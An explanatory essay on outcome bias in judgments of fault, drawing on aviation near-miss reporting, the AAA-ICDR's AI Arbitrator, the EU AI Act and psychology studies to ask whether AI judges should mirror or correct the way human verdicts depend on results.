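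### Near misses and just culture in aviation

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and controllers so that a warning from one airline can reach the others.

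According to a note to the international standard on air accident investigation, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". EU law requires an independent investigation of both, to prevent future accidents and not to apportion blame. These investigators give none of the five verdicts, so they can learn from a lucky crew without first proving that it did anything wrong.

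EU Regulation 376/2014 extends the same approach to everyday operations. Pilots, controllers and engineers must report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, normally within 72 hours, whether or not anyone came to harm. Since 2023, authorities have graded each reported event by the worst accident likely to have resulted and how close the event came to causing it. A near-collision between two full airliners can therefore rank above a minor accident that damaged an aircraft.

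People will not report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. The regulation therefore requires a *just culture*, in which staff are not punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations are not tolerated. An employee can lose protection for seriously disregarding an obvious risk if this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. Safety can be compromised without any harm occurring, so a pilot can lose protection after a flight that ended safely.

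In 2001 Denmark made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. According to the Danish air traffic service, controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, which is the best-known evidence that such protections encourage reporting. Controllers' mistakes are very unlikely to have increased 60-fold, so most such events must previously have gone unreported. NASA's reporting system, which began in 1976, has received more than two million reports. It is harder to show that reporting prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved, and no country has run a controlled trial.

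Luck still affects what happens to individuals. A US pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, but not if the violation involved an accident. The European protections leave national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor can still charge a pilot after a crash. Managers also already know what a mistake led to when they decide whether it was gross negligence, so just culture policies need their own safeguards against hindsight.

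### The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator

The AAA-ICDR, made up of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, was the first major arbitral institution to use an AI tool to generate awards, according to Mayer Brown. The AAA's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), describes a system trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined with expert-labelled examples. The AAA planned to benchmark draft awards against the judgment of legal experts.

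The system opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who had both agreed to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone. It now also takes commercial cases of the same kind, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the product's main page. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
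2. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries or comment on them.
3. The AI analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can give feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and issues the award.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", and the AI also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, although the AAA advertises the result as "100% Human Judgment". The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator changed a finding or accepted it. Once the award is out, they can ask the arbitrator to correct only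 clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

Human review is a sensible protection against invented citations and bad arithmetic. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA-ICDR tells arbitrators in its general guidance to check AI output against primary sources and keep control of the decision. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for catching the system's errors. But an arbitrator who has read about the collapsed wall is prone to the same hindsight bias as the arbitrators who wrote the awards used to train the system, and may well agree with a draft that treats the collapse as more foreseeable than it was.

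The procedure also combines questions that a split trial would separate. The parties submit everything in one set of filings, and the AI drafts its findings on breach and damages together. The rules allow the AAA or the human arbitrator to direct the AI, so either could perhaps add an earlier stage that deals only with conduct. The rules do not require such a stage, and they contain no equivalent of Rule 407.

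There is little evidence yet of how the system performs in practice. The law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) reported that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, describing these figures as "early results" on one page and "early testing" on another. The figures do not show how outcomes affect the system's drafts. In a video from its *AI Arbitrator* series, the AAA says that it evaluates the system for potential bias. A paired audit using construction files would be a useful addition.

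### The careless work that never reaches an award

The training awards probably include very few cases of carelessness that harmed no one, because people who weren't harmed have no reason to bring a claim. This is an inference from how disputes arise, not something the AAA has reported. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, asks which past cases went into the system, who won them and whether that biases it. Even a balanced mix of wins and losses would leave out the harmless cases.

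Suppose builders waterproof 10,000 roofs, 1,000 of them carelessly and the rest carefully. One in 20 of the careless roofs leaks, as does one in 300 of the careful ones, so there are 50 leaks from careless work and 30 from careful work. If a tenth of the leaks lead to an award, arbitrators decide five cases about careless work and three about careful work. They don't assess the 950 careless roofs that stay dry.

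A system trained on those eight awards can learn how arbitrators judge roofs that leaked, but not how they would have judged the same work if the roof had stayed dry. If hindsight led them to find two of the three careful builders negligent, the system would learn that standard as correct, and nothing in the training data would reveal the mistake. Comparing the system's judgments with new awards would not reveal it either, because the arbitrators who write those also know that the roof leaked. A system can therefore agree closely with expert judgment and still have the experts' outcome bias.

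This matters most when someone uses the system for another purpose. A builder might ask it in advance whether a cheaper membrane is good enough, or an insurer might use it to assess sites where nothing has gone wrong. Its answers would depend on how it extrapolated from failed work to work that had not failed.

The problem may be smaller in construction arbitration. Many disputes concern late payment, delay or the meaning of a contract, so fault may hardly come up. A claim for breach of contract, unlike one for negligence, doesn't require damage, so an owner can claim if a builder used thinner steel than the contract required, even if the building is sound. Some harmless faults will therefore reach an award. But the owner first has to discover the thin steel and decide that a claim is worth the $2,500 filing fee for the AI-led process.

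It is also unclear how much the past awards shape each draft. *The AI Arbitrator*, an article by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, describes the training set as documents-only construction awards, which suggests that the set resembles the system's original caseload. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* says that the association restricts the models to defined collections of text and uses retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If those passages come from past awards, selection could influence a draft through retrieval as well as training.

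Near-miss reports could supply the missing cases because they describe mistakes that did no harm, but pilots might stop filing them if they suspected that the reports were being used to train an AI judge of fault. Regulation 376/2014 prohibits the use of occurrence information to attribute blame or liability. The reports also contain no findings of fault to learn from. A better approach would be to write matched harmless versions of past cases and pay arbitrators to judge them, with each arbitrator seeing only one version of each case.

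### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, but the Act's preamble limits this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. A system that drafts binding arbitration awards fits that description, but one that only removes names from judgments does not. The Act would not apply to a purely American dispute, though it could apply if a tribunal in the EU used the same tool.

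The duties on these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). From then on, developers will have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible, examine their data for certain biases and use data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For a system that drafts awards, a collection of past awards might well be representative enough, even if every careless act in it had caused harm.

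The Act does not settle whether an AI judge of fault should reproduce or correct the influence of outcomes on blame. Some of these AI judges also fall outside this category. A motor insurer that uses AI to decide which driver was at fault is neither a court nor a dispute resolution body, and a chatbot's opinion about who was to blame for a quarrel has no legal effect.

### Harm that a judge must count

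Where a statute makes harm an element of an offence, an AI judge that ignored the harm would misapply the law. A court can convict Ruth of causing serious injury by careless driving only if it finds that she caused a serious injury, so it cannot convict Paul, who caused none, however similar his driving was. A developer who thinks this unfair can ask Parliament to change the law, but until it does, a system that applies the law has to treat the two drivers differently.

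Sentencing law leaves slightly more room to consider harm that didn't happen. In England and Wales, a court must consider the offender's culpability and any harm that the offence caused, was intended to cause or might foreseeably have caused. An AI system advising on Paul's sentence could therefore take into account the child he might have hit, but it could not recommend prison, because the maximum sentence for careless driving is a fine. In Ruth's case, it would have to take into account the injury that happened.

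The choice between careless and dangerous driving, by contrast, depends on the standard of driving. If the child's injuries led a system to call Ruth's glance dangerous rather than careless, her maximum sentence would rise from two years to five. The injury would then count twice, once lawfully as an element of the offence and once by mistake in the assessment of her driving. A two-stage AI judge could avoid this and still follow the statute by classifying the driving in its conduct stage.

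Arbitration gives designers more freedom because the parties agree on the procedure. A builder and an owner could agree to a first stage in which the AI assesses the workmanship without knowing whether the roof leaked.

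## Studies of whether people accept verdicts that ignore results

A builder and an owner may not want an outcome-blind procedure even if they are free to choose one, and people who hear about its verdicts may not respect them. The main argument for mirroring is that if verdicts depart too far from what most people think is just, people may respect the law less and be less inclined to obey it. An AI judge that gave Ruth and Paul the same verdict could have this effect even if the verdict was fair.

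### The case for following shared intuitions

The legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley developed this argument for criminal law. In *The Disutility of Injustice*, Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) distinguish *empirical desert*, the punishment that a community's shared intuitions support, from *deontological desert*, the punishment that moral philosophy supports. They argue that the law gains cooperation by following the community's intuitions, whether or not philosophers agree. So proving the Control Principle would not refute their argument. If most people still thought that Ruth deserved more punishment than Paul, a court that ignored them would lose some of its influence over how they behave.

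*Flouting the Law* (Nadler, 2005) describes Robinson and Darley's view that most people obey the law more because they want to do right or fear the disapproval of people they know than because they expect to be caught. On this view, criminal verdicts can strengthen both motives by showing what the community condemns, but only if people trust the courts to condemn the right things. That trust is especially useful when the harm a rule is meant to prevent is hard to see, as with using a phone while driving, since nearly everyone who does it gets home safely.

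The argument is stronger for some verdicts than for others. People who see Ruth and Paul side by side mostly judge their conduct equally wrong, and many also blame them equally. Equal findings on wrongness should therefore not shock anyone who hears about both drivers. Equal punishment might shock them, because the outcome in the leaf-pile study affected punishment much more than wrongness or blame.

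However, the law may sometimes give results more weight than the public wants, so following public intuitions could mean punishing bad results less harshly. Robinson and colleagues examined several rules, including felony murder, under which someone who commits a crime such as robbery can be guilty of murder if it leads to a death, even an unintended one. Across the rules they tested, participants generally chose much lower sentences than the courts had imposed. The American Law Institute has revised the Model Penal Code to make desert the main principle of sentencing. Under the revised text, sentences should be proportionate to both the harm done to victims and the offender's blameworthiness, so a court can adopt desert as its principle without ignoring results.

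Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, question whether shared intuitions are precise enough to follow. They gave 530 people twelve short crime stories in pairs and asked which offender in each pair should receive more punishment. Agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 among those who read the stories in their original form. But when the same people chose sentences from a list of 30 options, they disagreed widely. For a story in which a baby died in a car, the answers ranged from two weeks to the death penalty, even after excluding roughly the most extreme 5%. Only 14.5% of participants chose the most common sentence.

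Robinson answers that a ranking is enough. Once a legislature has fixed the maximum penalty, the ranking can be used to place other crimes below it. An AI judge could follow a ranking that put Ruth above Paul, but it could not work out from the ranking whether the child's injury should double Ruth's penalty or increase it by a tenth. And if the AI judge imposed the average of the sentences people chose for Ruth, most of those people would still think it too harsh or too lenient.

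### Unjust verdicts and willingness to obey

Nadler tested whether one unjust law makes people more willing to break unrelated ones. In her first experiment, 98 students read six newspaper stories, supposedly to rate the journalism. Three of the stories were about laws on seizing property, taxing income and letting landlords search flats. Some students read versions that made these laws seem just, and others read versions that made them seem unjust. A different experimenter then asked the students, in what looked like a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight offences, such as parking illegally or eating food in a shop without paying. Those who had read about unjust laws were more willing to break the law overall, by 0.41 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

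Her next experiment, with 228 students, used an unjust outcome instead of an unjust law. The students watched a news programme about David Cash, who walked away while his friend attacked a seven-year-old girl. The friend went on to murder her. Some students read that Cash went to prison for a year, and others read that he went unpunished. All of them then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had stolen a shopping trolley and faced life in prison under a three-strikes law. The evidence and the judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so any juror who acquitted him was disregarding the law.

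Cash's punishment did not significantly change the overall acquittal rate. According to Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, the men in one of Nadler's studies deferred to the law less after reading about the just outcome, while participants in another deferred less after reading about the unjust one. Nadler concluded that perceived injustice does not make everyone more willing to break the law in all circumstances.

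Robinson and colleagues got a clearer result with more extreme cases. Some participants read descriptions of seven real sentences, including eight years in prison for importing seafood in plastic rather than cardboard, and no jail for a serial rapist whose father was a diplomat. Participants then answered eight questions about how much they would trust and help the authorities, for example by handing in a gun they had found. Those who had read about more reasonable sentences averaged 6.22 on a nine-point scale, while two groups who had read about the unjust ones averaged about 5.2 and 5.0. The drop is noticeable, but these cases are a poor guide to how people would react to equal penalties for two equally careless drivers. Nobody could defend the rapist's sentence as fair, whereas an AI judge could at least explain to the public why it had treated Ruth and Paul alike.

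These studies relied on hypothetical choices, but Mullen and Nadler (2008) also measured behaviour in *Moral Spillovers*. In one study, participants read about a trial whose outcome supported, opposed or had nothing to do with their moral convictions. Participants whose convictions were violated were angrier, less willing to accept the outcome and more likely to keep a pen they had borrowed. So the effect can extend beyond what people say they would do, although keeping a pen is very different from deciding to drive carelessly.

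The main evidence against a strong effect comes from Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein. They asked 530 participants what the maximum sentences for 17 crimes were and what they should be. Participants who saw a wider gap between the two were slightly more willing to break the law. The correlation was 0.10 in one group, not statistically significant, and 0.22 in the other, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness.

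They then told 236 people about sentences that were either reasonable or very unreasonable, and found no significant difference in willingness to obey the law or cooperate with the authorities. They also found none in a second experiment with 289 people and more extreme sentences, including 20 years for stealing a T-shirt. If the groups were of equal size, each experiment had at least a 70% chance of detecting an effect as large as Nadler's, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect half that size. Both experiments could therefore easily have missed a small effect.

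Any effect may also fade quickly. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein gave Nadler's materials to law students and questioned roughly half immediately and the rest seven to ten days later. The table shows how willing the students were, on average, to break the law.

| What the students had read | Asked immediately | Asked 7–10 days later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.15 | 35.5 |
| Stories about unjustly harsh laws | 38.8 | 36.6 |
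| A story about an unjustly lenient outcome | 37.9 | 35.16 |

The immediate increases of about three points were statistically significant, but a week or so later there was no significant difference. Robinson's claim is about a legal system that repeatedly does what people think unjust, so this result does not refute it. An AI judge that decided thousands of cases could repeatedly give verdicts that people think unjust.

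People would also have to notice the verdicts for public respect to suffer. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein found that very few participants knew the sentencing laws where they lived, and arbitration awards are usually private. The risk is therefore greater when a criminal court sentences a driver for a death reported in the newspapers than when an arbitrator decides who should pay for a leaking roof.

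People may also accept an unexpectedly light penalty if they hear a reason for it. When Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked participants to sentence a man for his third drunk-driving offence, those who had read about an effective treatment programme chose sentences 43% shorter than those who had not. Telling people that Ruth was no more careless than a luckier driver gives them a different kind of reason, which may be less persuasive. But the result suggests that people's first reactions to a case don't strictly limit what they will accept.

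### Fair procedure and AI judges

The psychologist Tom Tyler explains respect for the law differently. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he found that people were more likely to comply if they thought the authorities were legitimate. He later argued that legitimacy depends on how fairly the police and courts apply the law, not on whether their decisions are favourable or even fair. If he is right, an AI judge could depart from people's intuitions about results without losing their respect, as long as it listened to both sides and treated them with dignity.

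People may not accept a verdict from a fair procedure when they feel certain about the right result. Nadler describes research by Linda Skitka and David Houston, who found that people with a strong conviction about a defendant's guilt judge the procedure by whether it reaches the verdict they want. Tyler disputes how far such convictions override concerns about procedure. This disagreement matters more in Ruth's case than in a construction dispute between a builder and an owner over a roof, where strong convictions are less likely. The child's parents may feel certain that Ruth belongs in prison and see a procedure that hides the injury as part of the injustice.

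In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human judge, but that a hearing and a decision people could understand narrowed the gap. The AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator works from documents alone and doesn't show the parties its analysis, so it lacks some features that might make it seem fairer.

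An outcome-blind rule should be easy to understand, because an award can state it in one sentence. But that sentence might do harm if it comes from an AI system. If the system says that the child's injuries did not affect the finding on Ruth's driving, people may take this as confirmation that a machine cannot care about a child, though they might see the same statement from a human judge as an effort to be fair. None of these experiments tested whether people would accept an AI verdict that openly ignored the result.

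### An experiment on openly outcome-blind verdicts

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to read an award in Ruth's case written by either a human or an AI judge. In half the awards, the judge would count the child's injury against Ruth, and in the rest the judge would explain that the injury had not affected the finding because Paul had driven in exactly the same way. The penalty would be the same in all four versions, so that people could not be objecting to the outcome-blind award simply because its penalty was lighter. Other versions could vary the penalty, include or leave out a hearing, and show a parallel award against Paul.

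Participants would say whether the award was fair, whether they would accept it if they were Ruth or the child's parent, and whether they would agree in advance to use such a judge. Researchers could also measure behaviour, for example by overpaying participants slightly and recording who returned the extra money. To test Robinson's claim about repeated injustice, they would need to show people several awards by the same judge over some weeks and measure the effects again later.

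To test whether openly ignoring the result reduces acceptance of an AI judge's verdicts more than a human judge's, the experiment would have to compare two differences, which takes many more people than measuring either one alone. Researchers would need about 784 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting an extra reduction of 0.2 standard deviations.

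### What human reviewers do with an AI's analysis

Where a human arbitrator makes the final decision, as in the AAA-ICDR's system, an outcome-blind finding stands only if the arbitrator also accepts it. The AI's analysis may make the arbitrator harsher. People decide how much to blame someone partly by considering what else the person could have done. Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger report in *Human vs. LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments* that people blamed an agent more after considering options produced by a language model than after thinking of options themselves. They attribute this to a difference in the kind of options that models and people suggest.

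The finding suggests how luck could affect verdicts, although it is not about luck and the conference abstract gives no effect size. A draft award might list a dozen things Ruth could have done, such as switching off her phone, slowing to 20 miles an hour or pulling over. A reviewer who read the list might blame her more, and nobody would compile such a list for Paul. Designers could reduce this risk by having the system list options from the conduct record alone and include only those a reasonable driver would have considered.

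A reviewer might also change a finding about conduct to change who gets paid. If Ruth was not negligent, she owes the child nothing, so an arbitrator who wants the child to have the money has a reason to find her negligent. To study a similar temptation, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, and to assign percentages of fault to the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it. The jurors then learned how the law would turn those percentages into payments, and could revise their answers.

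Some jurors learned about rules with sharp thresholds, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. These jurors moved a finding across the threshold in 10 of 258 cases (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among jurors who had not been told the rule. For the four threshold rules combined, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that telling jurors the rule raised the share of findings on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

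The few jurors who moved a share of the fault across a threshold did not mention the money when they explained why. They offered a new argument about the facts, repeated the old one or said nothing. One juror cut a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore his compensation, and gave nearly the same reasons as before. An arbitrator's written reasons may therefore not reveal why a finding changed, so keeping the AI's original finding for comparison is useful.

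This experiment probably understates the temptation. The jurors had already divided the fault twice before they learned the rules, which may have made them reluctant to change their answers, and no real victim stood to lose anything. A study of actual verdicts by Best and Donohue, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% of the fault in states where doing so bars compensation. Those verdicts involved real money, but a comparison between states cannot prove that the rule caused the difference.

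The same study found a human pattern that an AI judge should probably not copy. Jurors could at first assign fault to the AI system, and 36% of those who passed the attention checks did so in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault. In 73% of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the system, they then raised the victim's or the user's share instead of moving all of the system's share to the company. Some of these increases were only proportional to everyone's original share, but in 27% of cases the victim or the user took on more than that. An AI judge that copied these allocations could reduce a victim's compensation because people had first blamed a machine.

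### Forecasting verdicts and settling claims

Predictability is a separate argument for mirroring human blame patterns. Most parties would rather settle than fight, and they base settlements on the verdict they expect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the child would receive £200,000 if the judge found Ruth negligent, and that a hearing would cost each side £20,000.

| Chance of a negligence finding, as each side sees it | Least the child's side will accept | Most Ruth's insurer will pay | Can they settle? |
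| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both say 60% | £100,000 | £140,000 | Yes |
| Both say 30% | £40,000 | £80,000 | Yes |
| Child's side says 60%, insurer says 30% | £100,000 | £80,000 | No |

Lowering both forecasts from 60% to 30% changes the settlement amount but does not make a settlement harder to reach. The two sides fail to settle only when the child's side's forecast exceeds the insurer's by more than 20 percentage points, which is their combined costs divided by the damages. To help parties settle, an AI judge therefore has to make their forecasts agree, which it can do without reproducing human verdicts.

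A published rule that ignores outcomes could make verdicts at least as predictable as a human pattern that lawyers have to infer from past awards, particularly if both sides could submit the agreed record of conduct for a trial run. An AI judge that consistently mirrored human verdicts and offered the same trial run would be just as predictable. The argument from predictability therefore supports consistency and publication more than mirroring.

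Mirroring human judges has an advantage at first, because lawyers already know roughly how those judges decide, whereas a new rule has no track record. Lawyers would also disagree about what belongs in the conduct record. If the parties could still take the case to an ordinary court, they would have to forecast that court's verdict too.

Drivers, unlike lawyers, need to know the penalty before they act. Under an outcome-blind rule, Ruth could in principle know before picking up her phone what penalty she would face if a judge examined her driving. If penalties follow results, hers depends on whether a child steps out, which she cannot know. Few drivers look up such rules, but a construction firm choosing between two ways to waterproof a roof might well.

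Whether people agree to an outcome-blind judge also depends on when they decide. Once a roof has leaked, an owner whose claim benefits from hindsight has good reason to refuse one. When the builder and the owner sign the contract, neither knows whether the roof will leak or whose fault it will be, so they have more reason to choose the rule they both think fair.

### Who loses under each policy

Neither policy is better for everyone affected.

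| Person | Mirroring | Correcting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth, who was careless and injured a child | Receives a harsher verdict than Paul | Gains, unless the judge raises Paul's verdict to her level |
| Paul, who was careless and injured nobody | Usually escapes any verdict | Loses if someone examines his driving |
| A careful driver who injures a child | May be found negligent because of hindsight | Is more likely to be cleared |
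| The injured child | Is more likely to receive compensation | May lose compensation that depended on hindsight |

A correcting policy can benefit the careful driver at the child's expense. If an outcome-blind judge assessed flood precautions as Kamin and Rachlinski's planning group did, rather than as their trial group did, 33 more of every 100 flooded owners would lose their claims. That may be the correct legal result, but those owners would still have flood damage. A fund that compensated people regardless of fault could help them without requiring a finding that a careful city was negligent, though somebody would have to pay for it.

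People who receive compensation may still feel that the verdict ignored what happened to them. The owner of a damaged roof may be satisfied with an award that acknowledges the harm, even if the finding of fault disregards it. But bereaved parents may think the sentence itself should reflect the death, and families have campaigned for longer maximum sentences for fatal dangerous driving. None of the experiments on compliance asked victims what they would accept.

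Designers who measured acceptance by counting complaints would hear far more from the people whom correcting disappoints than from those whom mirroring harms. A careful driver who looks negligent only in hindsight may believe the verdict and never complain, and the pedestrians whom Paul will endanger next year do not know who they are.
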